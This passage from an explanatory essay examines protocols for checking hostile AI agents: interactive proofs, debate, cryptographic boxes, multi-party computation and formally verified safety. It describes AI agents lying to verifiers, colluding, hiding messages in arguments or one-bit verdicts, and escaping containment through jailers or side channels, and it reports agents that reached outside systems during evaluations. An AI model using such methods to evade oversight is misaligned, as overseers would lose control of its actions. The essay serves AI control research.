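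| Step | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 3 | 5 |
| First formula | 3X | X + 2 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 3 = 3, as claimed | 2 + 3 = 5, as claimed |
| Its value at x₁ = 4 | 12, which becomes 5 | 6 |
| Second formula | 4X + 4 | 2X + 2 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 4 + 8 = 12, which becomes 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Its value at x₂ = 3 | 16, which becomes 2 | 8, which becomes 1 |
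| Verifier's own value of g(4, 3) | 16, which becomes 2 | 16, which becomes 2 |
| Result | Accept | Reject |

The liar can't send the true formula 3X, because its values at 0 and 1 don't add up to 5. Any other formula of the same kind agrees with 3X for at most one of the seven numbers. For X + 2 that number is 1, so if the verifier had drawn 1, the liar could have told the truth from then on and won. After any other draw, he has to defend another false value in the next round, where again at most one number would let him succeed. His chance of success is at most 1 − (6/7)², or about 27 per cent. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 in place of 7, his chance would be less than one in a billion billion.

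A verifier could check a sum of four numbers faster by adding them directly. The protocol saves work when there are many unknowns. With 100 unknowns, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of g.

### Making the agent prove a "no"

The protocol can show that a puzzle has no solution. The puzzle's rules are first written as a formula that equals 1 for each solution and 0 for everything else. Multiplication represents "and", and 1 − x represents "not x". For example, the rule "x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₁ is not 1" becomes x₁x₂(1 − x₁), which is 0 for every choice of zeros and ones. Adding up the formula's values over all such choices gives the number of solutions, so proving that the sum is 0 proves that there are none.

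A 2022 proposal used interactive proofs to repair Christiano's scheme with the genies. The owner no longer treats silence as a "no" and accepts a "no" only if the genie backs it with an interactive proof. In the toy puzzle, 0110 is a solution, so the genie asked about the first digit can't prove that no solution starts with 0, except by a lucky draw. The genie can still stay silent, but the owner then knows he has no answer and doesn't go on to ask whether a solution starts with 10.

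This stops the agent from choosing which solution the principal receives, as long as the intermediary releases nothing until it has a proof for every question. If the principal watched a series of 80 questions as it ran, an agent could send a little over six bits of information by choosing where to stop. An agent that refuses altogether can still push the principal towards a different problem, as in the earlier case of withheld answers, and according to the 2022 proposal itself, this may make the idea unworkable.

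The principal can't conclude that a silent agent is hostile, because proving that a puzzle has no solution may be far harder than finding one. For a sum with 100 unknowns, a prover working directly would have to add about 2¹⁰⁰ terms to write the first formula, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion terms a second. Shamir's theorem guarantees that a prover with a polynomial amount of memory can give the right answers, but not that it can do so in a practical amount of time. An agent might find a solution to one puzzle by insight and still be unable to prove that another has none.

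For some calculations the honest prover's work is manageable. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum devised a "doubly-efficient" interactive proof, in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier much less. According to Chen and colleagues, the verifier's work grows mainly with the size of the input and the depth of the calculation, which is the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. A calculation with a trillion steps might have a depth of only a few thousand, if most of the steps could run side by side. Such a proof would let the town check a huge simulation of its reservoir on an ordinary computer. It would not help the engineers prove something they couldn't work out themselves.

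### Why judgement defeats these methods

The town might also want to know whether the people downstream would accept an evacuation plan. No formula gives the answer, and somebody has to ask them. A judgement query is a question put to a human being, or to any other black box whose answers nobody can derive by formula. (Complexity theorists call the black box an oracle, which is a different thing from an oracle AI.)

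The last step of the sum-check protocol doesn't work with judgement queries. In that step, the verifier had to calculate g at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, although the original question concerned only zeros and ones. He could do this because he had a formula for g. If 0 stands for the old evacuation plan and 1 for the new one, the residents can give an opinion of either, but 4 doesn't correspond to any plan they could judge.

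The difficulty extends beyond this one protocol. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false once calculations may consult a black box. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover can cover all such calculations efficiently, and explain why. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve all of its 10,000 clauses, and the prover claims that the lawyer would. If exactly one clause is bad, a verifier who shows her 100 clauses at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. To be sure, he has to show her every clause, which is the work he hoped to avoid.

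### A second team to attack the first

Christiano suggested that an employer whose employees are much smarter than he is could hire two teams. Team A proposes an idea and wins if the employer judges it good. Team B wins if it convinces him that it isn't. The employer then only has to recognise a flaw when team B shows it to him, rather than find it himself.

Christiano wanted team B to be better informed than team A, with more time and as much access as possible to team A's thinking. Two AI systems might even share the same mental state. But a strong critic can find some fault with almost anything and may resort to threats or emotional appeals, so he suggested that the employer should sometimes reject an idea without rewarding team B. Team B might also hold back criticism of a proposal that it wanted the employer to adopt. To prevent this, he proposed making both teams care more about the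 reward for winning than about what happened to the idea, and hiring a new team A after each rejection so that nobody gained from a second attempt.

The genies had to meet this same condition, and it is no easier to guarantee here. Failure is also worse here, because a critic that withholds an objection lets a bad idea through.

### What a willing opponent makes possible

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei turned the two teams into a formal game called debate. Two AIs defend opposite answers before a human judge, narrowing their disagreement until the judge can settle it. Irving and his colleagues proved that debate can handle every problem in PSPACE, and Chen and colleagues note that this result, unlike Shamir's, still holds when judgement queries are added. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and in practice the honest side might need exponentially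 more time than the liar.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that assumption for problems a human could check with enough patience. Suppose a procedure has T steps, some of which require human judgement. Debater A carries it out and writes down every step. Debater B does the same work and points to any step that A got wrong. The verifier checks only that step, asking a human if it involves judgement. B has no error to point to if every step is right, but if A's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by following the procedure.

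They prove that an honest debater needs at most a constant times T log T steps, and that the verifier needs only a constant number of judgement queries, however large T is. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. With the 10,000-clause contract, B would name the bad clause and the lawyer would read only that one.

In this version, each side can cross-examine copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. A simpler version without cross-examination works for problems that need little memory. A describes the state of the calculation at the halfway point, and B says which half contains the error. They repeat this on that half until one step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps.

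People don't always agree, so a third version treats each judgement as a probability. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and A leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. A must predict what proportion of human raters would see the flaw, say three quarters. If B objects, the verifier asks raters about that one study, and A wins if the proportion who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

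Small errors in many such predictions might add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore requires a number K such that, if the chance of a "yes" to each judgement query shifts by no more than δ, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on T, but it can be very large. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written samples about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The theorem is about how the number grows, so a practical version could probably use far fewer.

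Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge two other assumptions. The debaters must be able to write out an argument that a human could in principle have checked in full, and they must predict human judgement very accurately. The theorem also treats the human's answer as the truth. If the judge tends to get certain questions wrong, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards them.

The most important limit for a principal facing hostile agents is that the guarantee against a lying A holds only if B plays to win. Chen and colleagues doubt that it's realistic to assume two equally able AIs that are properly motivated to compete, one of which tells the truth. Two copies of the same hostile system would be a poor choice, for the same reason that Christiano's genies were. Debate also gives up the narrow channel, because somebody has to read what the agents write, and an agent can hide a message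 in an argument just as it can in a proof.

### Lies that nobody can locate

Even a willing opponent may be unable to find the error. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two huge secret primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Debater A still claims that x is prime. He splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. His opponent, B, knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If B challenges one, A splits that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

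The doubly-efficient protocol avoids the trap by requiring A to write out the whole argument, which is impossible when the argument depends on a search through all those numbers. This requirement also excludes many honest arguments in which each side knows the answer to every subclaim but nobody could write out all the supporting detail.

The 2025 protocol keeps the splitting, but B now only has to give the probability that each claim is true, instead of finding the false one. A then has to pick one of these estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, B can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so he will usually pick a range without one, where B's estimate is off by only 0.1. If A splits that range into ten, B can give each new claim 99 per cent, and the error falls to 0.01.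 A's reward depends on the size of the errors he finds, so he gains little by hiding the flaw from everyone.

An honest A can beat a dishonest B by following B's error from level to level. B eventually has to contradict either his earlier estimate or the human judge in the last round. The rewards grow each round, so catching B at the end outweighs any earlier losses.

B might still hide a large error by spreading it thinly over many subclaims. To prevent this, the protocol needs arguments whose conclusions aren't too sensitive to changes in their subclaims. An argument has sensitivity at most s (ρ in the paper) if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of changing, the conclusion has at most a chance sε of changing. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, its sensitivity is ten, because a change in any one of them overturns it. If a conclusion is decided by majority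 vote and two thirds of a large number of studies support it, its sensitivity is only about four, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse it.

An honest A may lose if he can't find an argument with low sensitivity, but B can still beat a dishonest A. The protocol therefore rejects some useful answers to keep out false ones, which is the right tradeoff for a principal who fears a catastrophe.

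The guarantee has weaknesses, though. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one, so a hostile agent might save its lie for the question that matters. B's computing costs also contain a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims this is about a billion. And the proof shows only that a good strategy for B exists, since the method it uses to construct one needs to know the true answers. (An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability badly. A corrected version appeared in July 2026.)

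### An opponent who only has to toss coins

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one that holds for every question. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical method, and counts 66 that do. A majority is 50, so if she is lying about the conclusion, at least 17 of her 66 papers do not support the method, and Bob has at least about a 26 per cent chance of picking one of them at random. But if she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false one would change the result, and Bob's chance could be as low as 2 per cent. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too sensitive.

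For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If the sensitivity is no more than an agreed limit s, Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. When the conclusion is wrong, his chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/s.

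Alice then has to defend the subclaim he picked by splitting it further, and after d levels a human judges the one that remains. If her original claim was false, she loses with a probability of at least

1/sᵈ.

With a limit of four and three levels, Bob's chance of catching her in one debate is 1 in 64. He can raise it to 99 per cent by running the debate 293 times, with one human judgement each time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking all of them would take 970,299 judgements.

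Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats the human judge as a black box, using no knowledge of how the judge reaches a judgement. When the sensitivity is at least s at every level, a checker needs at least 0.98 × sᵈ judgements to be right 99 per cent of the time, or 63 in this example.

Bob only calculates the weights and makes a random choice, so he doesn't need to know which of Alice's subclaims are false. For simple rules such as a majority vote, it seems a trusted program could do both. The principal would then not need a second agent, who might conspire with the first. A human would still have to agree that the subclaims bear on the conclusion, and Alice would still write the subclaims that the human reads.

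The limit on sensitivity is a serious drawback for preventing catastrophes. The claim "This software contains no hidden way to flood the valley" is as sensitive as a claim can be, because one bad line among 10,000 makes it false. A capable and willing critic could point to the line, but random sampling probably would not find it. The town would do better to ask for a formal proof, or for a design in which several independent safeguards must fail before the valley floods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that future protocols might use Lean proofs for precise claims and debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

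### Going back to one prover

Chen and colleagues start without a second debater and ask what conditions make a single prover enough. One condition is robustness, which is closely related to low sensitivity. A procedure is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers to its judgement queries are wrong. They think this condition is natural for human judgement, which is often mistaken, and suggest that designers could make a procedure more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

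In their simplest protocol, the prover first writes down every judgement query in the procedure with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so the prover cannot change an entry later. It then uses the cryptographer Joe Kilian's method to prove that the procedure would produce the claimed result with these answers. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks a human the same questions.

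If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε),

which is always less than 14 per cent. If ε is 1 per cent, the verifier needs 200 human judgements, even if the procedure contains a million. With 1,000 judgements, the chance of missing the lie falls to about one in 23,000. A prover who lies about fewer than 1 per cent of the answers may escape notice, but by assumption those lies can't change the result.

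This arrangement gives a hostile agent less room to send messages than debate does, because the procedure fixes the questions. The agent can influence what the human reads only by giving false answers that change later questions. But the principal has to rely on cryptography, because the guarantee covers only provers that work in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but these need more rounds and more work from the verifier. The extra work may be worthwhile if the agent is far more capable than its makers.

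Their other condition puts no limit on how sensitive the procedure can be, but requires the black box's answers to follow a polynomial of fairly low degree. The verifier can then ask about points that have no meaning in the original problem, as in the sum-check protocol, and one question at a random point is enough. People don't answer questions in this way, but a database can after a standard mathematical extension. The verifier still needs someone he trusts to compute the extended values.

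Both protocols assume that the verifier has a description of the procedure but lacks the time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can describe the procedure, as with Christiano's employer and Wentworth's client with the red lines. They have not yet tested their protocols in practice, and they don't know which real tasks are robust enough.

### Training models to play prover and verifier

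In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) tried to have AI systems learn such protocols by training weak verifiers to question stronger provers whose goals did not fully match their own. The first task was to tell whether two networks of about ten points were the same apart from their labels. With one prover and several rounds of questions, the verifiers learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, and the gain was largest for those that couldn't solve the task alone. Verifiers that used debate, or that had to decide after a single message, did not improve. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple solution when a verifier can question one prover.

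The second task was closer to the town's problem. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program did what a written description required. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifiers, both much less capable than the models of 2026. Every protocol improved on a verifier trained alone. The best two, one with a single prover and one with two provers that couldn't communicate, improved on it by around 11 per cent.

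Part of that gain may have come from the training method. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the method to stop verifiers from rejecting too many programs, the verifier working alone became much more accurate, while the protocols improved only slightly or got worse. But under every protocol, the change reduced the number of programs that verifiers misjudged in all of ten attempts, and debate did particularly well on this measure. This measure is more relevant to catastrophes, though ten attempts on a fixed set of programs are weak evidence of how verifiers would fare against an adversary looking for the one program that always gets through.

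A trained verifier also lacks the soundness guarantee of Freivalds' check, which lets the town calculate the chance of error without knowing anything about the engineers. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety. They add that the training rewards a powerful model for misleading a weaker one, and that a model might use what it learned to mislead people.

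## Can the agent be cut off from every channel except the checker?

These checks cover only what the agent submits. A proof checker can reject the engineers' faulty program for the dam, but it can't stop them from slipping a note to the cleaner or phoning the mayor. The principal is protected only if the checker is the agent's only way of affecting the world. People can enforce this restriction more thoroughly on a program than on a person, because a program can run while encrypted.

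### Secrets in a bill

Butler Lampson described a version of this difficulty, the confinement problem, in 1973. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) revisits his example. A customer gives confidential data to a program, which processes the data and sends a bill to the program's owner. The owner must not learn the data, but the program can hide information in the exact amount of the bill. The customer can close this channel by calculating the bill herself and letting the owner only accept or reject it. Lampson suspected that nobody could close every such channel even in moderately complicated systems, and he advised limiting how much information the remaining channels could carry.

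Schroeder de Witt argues that reducing a channel's capacity does not necessarily reduce the harm if intelligent agents are at both ends. Without discussing it, the agents may both recognise which fact about the customer would hurt her most, and a single bit can then be enough to reveal it. A limit on capacity therefore limits the harm only under further conditions. For example, the agents might share too little knowledge to settle on the same fact, or the remaining capacity might be too small to convey any seriously damaging one.

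His argument concerns stolen secrets, but it applies to sabotage too. If the engineers have an accomplice at the dam, one bit can tell him whether to open the gates tonight. The checker's verdict could be that bit, since the engineers can choose whether to submit a valid proof. The town would have to keep the verdict from any possible accomplice.

### Locked rooms

The town can isolate its engineers only by physical means, such as a guarded room with a slot that leads to the checker, and the guards then become another channel. A commenter on Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* imagined an inventor whom a dictator locks in a dungeon and orders to build a superweapon. The inventor could finish in a week, but instead he shows off impressive prototypes, asks for more materials and secretly builds something to escape with. Others replied that these tricks depend on a jailer who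 watches, listens and brings supplies, and that the AI in Christiano's proposal would have no such jailer.

Ordinary computers also leak information, because a running program makes its machine give off heat and radio waves that can act as side channels. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Telephone noticed that an encryption machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory. The spikes revealed the secret message, even though the cipher was mathematically unbreakable. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* cites confirmed leaks from isolated computers over distances of up to 87.5 metres, and warns that even metal cages built to block electromagnetic fields don't stop all such leaks. Isolation can also fail in more ordinary ways. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had reached outside systems during evaluations that were meant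 to be contained.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. In one simple scheme for encrypting single bits, the secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a small random number, odd for 1 and even for 0, and adds a random multiple of p. To decrypt the result, the holder of the key divides it by p and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. The table shows an example with p = 101.

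| | Encrypted number | Remainder | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 3 + 7 × 101 = 710 | 3 | 1 |
| Second bit | 2 + 12 × 101 = 1,214 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 710 + 1,214 = 1,924 | 5 | 1 |
| Product | 710 × 1,214 = 861,940 | 6 | 0 |

Somebody who doesn't know p can still add and multiply 710 and 1,214. The sum decrypts to 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and the product decrypts to 1 only if both are. With these two operations and the constant 1, a programmer can build any computation. (Real keys are far longer than three digits.)

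The small random numbers, which cryptographers call noise, grow with every step. Here, multiplication turned 3 and 2 into 6. Once the noise exceeds half of p, the remainder may no longer give the right bit. In 2009 Craig Gentry got around this by having the computer run the decryption procedure under a fresh layer of encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with less noise, so the calculation can continue for as long as necessary.

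Homomorphic encryption can hide a program as well as its inputs, because the program's code is itself an input to an interpreter, the software that runs it. Christiano made this point in reply to several commenters on his proposal who thought that the encryption could hide only a program's inputs. A computer can therefore run an encrypted program while revealing only an upper limit on its length and running time.

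### The cryptographic box

In December 2010, shortly before publishing his thought experiment about the genies, Christiano proposed using this technique to contain a dangerous AI. For a problem with one checkable answer, the procedure would work as follows.

1. The principal makes a public key, which encrypts, and a secret key, which decrypts. He keeps the secret key well away from the computer that will run the AI.
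2. He encrypts the AI's code, together with all the information it will need.
3. The computer runs the encrypted AI for a fixed number of steps, so that timing carries no message. The AI's answer has a fixed length and stays encrypted.
4. The principal deletes the AI.
5. The computer runs the checker on the encrypted answer, which produces one encrypted bit, "accepted" or "not accepted".
6. The principal decrypts that bit and nothing else. If the checker rejected the answer, he deletes it unread. If the checker accepted it, he decrypts it.

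In Christiano's more ambitious main example, the answer would be the code of a second AI. The checker, if anyone could write one, would have to certify that this AI was friendly. The principal would then run the second AI, still encrypted, and decrypt only its message.

Until the principal decrypts something, running the AI is guaranteed to have "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world". Suppose the AI could make the lights flicker. Anyone could then tell an encrypted copy of it from an encrypted copy of a harmless program of the same length by running both and watching the lights. The encryption is secure only if no feasible test can tell two such copies apart, so if the AI could affect the world, someone could break the encryption.

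This argument also covers heat and radio waves, which is the box's main advantage over a locked room. The computer that runs the AI handles only encrypted numbers, so its emissions can reveal only what those numbers reveal. One commenter suggested that the AI might send Morse code by pausing. Christiano replied that it can't pause, because the computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever the AI is thinking. Another commenter asked whether the AI could use the public key to work out how its own thoughts would look once encrypted. It couldn't, because the encryption also depends on random numbers that the principal keeps secret.

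The principal can still be influenced by his own guesses about what is in the box. One commenter feared that the AI would create humanlike minds and threaten to torture them unless the principal released it. The AI can't communicate this threat, but the principal might imagine it and give in. Christiano answered that the box doesn't make this danger worse, since people could worry about such an AI before anyone had built it.

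He considered the checker the weak point. The AI can submit a very long answer designed to exploit a fault in the checker, and several of Lean's recent faults would have allowed this. He recommended using only checkers simple enough for someone to prove how they behave on every possible input. Encryption makes such proofs more important, because the principal can't watch the checker run or examine the answers it rejects.

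### Who keeps the key

The guarantee doesn't cover the machine that encrypts the AI and decrypts the verdict. That machine uses the secret key, and its emissions might reveal the key to a sufficiently powerful AI with access to enough sensors. Christiano suggested doing these steps on a quantum computer, which he thought could probably prevent any leak. He thought a formal proof of security would require the principal to shred the key and use a new cryptographic tool to reveal the final message.

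The key holder is also a risk, because he may be curious enough to decrypt an answer the checker rejected, and that answer might be written to manipulate him. Christiano hoped cryptographers could design a limited key that would open only accepted answers, so that the key holder could destroy the original. Christiano later pointed to program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it without finding out how it works. An obfuscated program could contain the key and decrypt only answers that had passed the check. He expected this to be even less competitive than homomorphic encryption.

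Whoever controls the key and the checker also decides whether a superintelligent system is released. *The Pragmatic Side of Cryptographically Boxing AI*, a critique from August 2024, warns that concentrating this much power might be as dangerous as a misaligned AI. It suggests dividing the key so that, for example, at least three of five holders must cooperate to decrypt anything. This would also stop a single curious holder from reading a rejected answer.

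### What if the cipher breaks?

The security of Gentry's scheme depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in a space of many dimensions. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard. A proof that any homomorphic encryption scheme is secure would also prove that P and NP are different, which mathematicians have been unable to do.

New ciphers have a mixed record. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* reports that SIKE had passed early rounds of testing by the American standards agency NIST before an attack in 2022 broke it in an hour on an ordinary PC. SIKE did not use lattices, but in April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University announced a quantum attack on ciphers that do. Schneier's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* explains that the attack, had it worked, would have broken essentially all lattice-based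 homomorphic encryption. Other researchers found an error in it within days, and the attack failed.

AI systems are becoming good at finding weaknesses in ciphers. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks the timing is nearly ideal because the world is now choosing new ciphers and AI could expose the weak ones. That would help a principal test the box before using it. If someone broke the cipher afterwards, the guarantee would no longer hold. The AI would still need a way to exploit the weakness from inside a computation whose steps it can't choose, but the principal could no longer prove that no such way existed.

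### The price of encrypted thinking

Encrypted computation is slow partly because each bit becomes a large number and the computer must keep reducing the noise in those numbers. Encryption also rules out most shortcuts. An ordinary program can look up a single item in memory, but an encrypted one has to process every item to avoid revealing which one it needs. When a program chooses between two calculations, the computer has to do both.

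In 2010 Christiano guessed that an encrypted program might run a couple of billion times slower than normal on specialised hardware, and thought good researchers might eventually reduce the slowdown to a factor of 100. The 2024 critique put the slowdown at a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The table applies these figures to an AI that would otherwise need two hours to solve a problem.

| Slowdown | Time for a two-hour job |
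|---|---|
| 100 times | 8 days |
| 1,000 times | 12 weeks |
| 1,000,000 times | 228 years |
| 2,000,000,000 times | 456,000 years |

According to the critique, better chips probably wouldn't solve the problem, because encryption increases the amount of computation needed. Even after several breakthroughs, encrypted computation would, by its estimate, cost 10 to 100 times as much as ordinary computation, and it argues that no company would volunteer to pay ten times as much to develop an AI. This seems a strong argument about what companies will do voluntarily.

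The technical case is weaker. The critique uses a formula in which computing time doubles with each further step in the longest chain of operations, which would make any long computation impossible. With Gentry's method, however, computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. The critique also says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds normally. That is a slowdown of billions of times, far above the range the critique itself gives. The discrepancy may arise partly because some schemes pack many values into one encrypted number and process them together, which makes the average time per value much lower.

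Neural networks suit this approach fairly well, because they mostly do the same additions and multiplications whatever the input. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system that ran all 32 layers of an eight-billion-parameter language model on one graphics processor, with an encrypted input of 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Choosing the next word is harder. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) explains that the model has to compare the scores of many candidates, and comparing encrypted numbers takes a lot of computation. The chosen word also stays encrypted, so the computer can't look it up in a table to begin the next step.

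Adding processors doesn't always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system ran more slowly on eight consumer graphics processors than on four, because the links between them were too slow. The paper's own system automatically plans how to divide the work to suit the available hardware.

These systems show that encrypted AI is possible on a small scale, but they were built to protect users' privacy. The Llama system encrypts the user's input and leaves the model's parameters readable. Christiano's box has to encrypt the AI as well, which takes more computation, and an AI worth putting in such a box would probably have far more than eight billion parameters. Christiano later wrote that the cryptography in his proposal was fine but that he no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

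### Dividing the AI among several computers

If a box had perfect secrecy, even someone with unlimited computing power could learn nothing from the encrypted data, so its secrecy would not depend on any unproved assumption that certain problems are hard to solve. In December 2023, *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* announced a plan to build such a box using Min Liang's quantum encryption scheme. The box would need a quantum computer but would make programs at most three times slower.

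About four months later, the same author found a flaw, described in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*. If a program repeats itself every two steps for one input and every three for another, the encrypted data repeat at the same intervals, so an observer can tell which input the program received. A partial repair supported too few operations to run every program. The author also worried that a fast and secure box would let people hide the training of a dangerous AI on rented computers.

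The July 2026 post replaces the quantum scheme with secure multi-party computation, which two groups of cryptographers invented independently in the 1980s. This technique divides the program among at least three computers so that no single computer holds any information about the program.

To divide a secret number s, the principal picks a random number a and draws the line s + ax. He gives the line's height at x = 1 to the first computer, at x = 2 to the second and at x = 3 to the third. One point gives no information about s, the line's height at x = 0, because a line through that point could have any slope, but two points are enough to calculate s. The table shows how the secrets 3 and 2 are divided using the lines 3 + 2x and 2 + 4x, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 7.

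| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Second number | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Product | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each computer adds or multiplies its own two shares. The sums lie on a new line that gives the right answer, 5. The products lie on a parabola, which takes three points to identify, so the computers must exchange disguised numbers to turn it back into a line before they continue. Two computers are not enough, because multiplying secret bits in this way would reveal something to one of them.

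A demonstration used this method to run a large pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Each step took about a second, three times as long as without protection. But the three "computers" were lists in a single Python program, and real ones would have to be far apart. If any two leaked their shares to each other, the secret would be exposed. The method therefore replaces an unproved mathematical assumption with a physical one, and side channels between the computers become dangerous again.

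The post recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart, perhaps underground and inside metal cages, but says even this may not be enough. A signal takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, which allows at most about 300,000 exchanges a second, whereas an ordinary processor performs billions of operations a second. The computers can prepare some exchanges in advance and combine independent multiplications, but they can't avoid the delay in a long chain of multiplications that each depend on the last.

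Experience with language models also suggests a slowdown of more than three times. *Cachemir* (2026), on generating text under homomorphic encryption, cites a paper on Puma, an earlier multi-party system. That paper's title claims secure use of a seven-billion-parameter model "in five minutes". Without protection, the same model produces text in seconds on a single graphics processor.

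## Can "no catastrophe" be stated precisely enough to be proved?

Even with a sealed box and a sound checker, the town would have only a theorem about symbols. To conclude that the valley will stay dry, it also needs formal descriptions of how the dam and river behave and of what counts as a flood. Engineers can supply both for a simple system such as a pressure tank, although they may leave out an effect that matters. Harm to people in general is much harder to define, and researchers who hope to prove AI systems safe mostly want to start with narrower claims.

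### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) splits a safety guarantee into three components. The world model formally describes how the AI's actions lead to consequences. The safety specification states, in the model's terms, which consequences are acceptable. The verifier, which may be a proof checker, establishes that, if the model is right, the AI or its output meets the specification.

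Without a world model, people can prove only how a program's outputs depend on its inputs. The town could prove that a controller sends the command "shut" whenever a gauge reads more than 9.6. Whether a tank then bursts depends on the valve, the air and the steel.

Let R be all the courses of events that could really follow if the town ran the system, and let M be those that the world model allows. Let S be those that satisfy the specification, and D those without a disaster. The town wants everything in R to be in D, and it can draw that conclusion if

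R ⊆ M ⊆ S ⊆ D,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". A proof checker can confirm the middle step, M ⊆ S, because both sets have formal definitions. It can't confirm that the model allows for everything that could really happen (R ⊆ M), or that every outcome the specification permits is free of disaster (S ⊆ D). People have to judge those steps from evidence about the world.

The world model doesn't have to be exact. If it allows things that never happen, the theorem is harder to prove but the conclusion is still sound. Dalrymple and his colleagues therefore want world models to err on the side of allowing too much.

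### A tank that must stay below 10 bar

Suppose the dam's gates run on compressed air from a steel tank that may burst above 10 bar. The engineers supply an AI controller that nobody in the town understands. Once a second, the controller sends a request to open or shut the tank's inlet from a compressor, which a simple gatekeeper program either carries out or blocks.

The world model assumes that the pressure rises by at most 0.3 bar in a second when the inlet is open, that it doesn't rise when the inlet is shut, and that the gauge is never wrong by more than 0.1 bar. The model sets no limit on how fast the pressure can fall, because the gates may use air at any time. The specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. The gatekeeper opens the inlet only if the gauge reads 9.6 bar or less.

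The table shows that if the pressure is within the limit at one moment, it is still within the limit a second later.

| Inlet | Highest possible pressure now | Largest rise in a second | Highest possible pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Open | 9.6 + 0.1 = 9.7 | 0.3 | 10 |

A tank that starts at 10 bar or less therefore stays at or below 10 bar as long as the assumptions hold. The proof relies only on the gatekeeper's rule, not on the AI's reasoning, so it applies even if the AI is hostile.

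Control engineers call the quantity used in such a proof a barrier certificate. It is a function B of the system's state that is zero or less at the start and positive in every unsafe state, and no step the model allows can raise it from zero or less to a positive value. For the tank, B is p − 10, where p is the pressure. Finding a suitable B for a power grid with thousands of changing quantities may take a long search, but checking a proposed one is usually easier. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for a British research programme, includes barrier certificates among the kinds of evidence that an untrusted AI could find and a trusted program could check.

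### An effect the model leaves out

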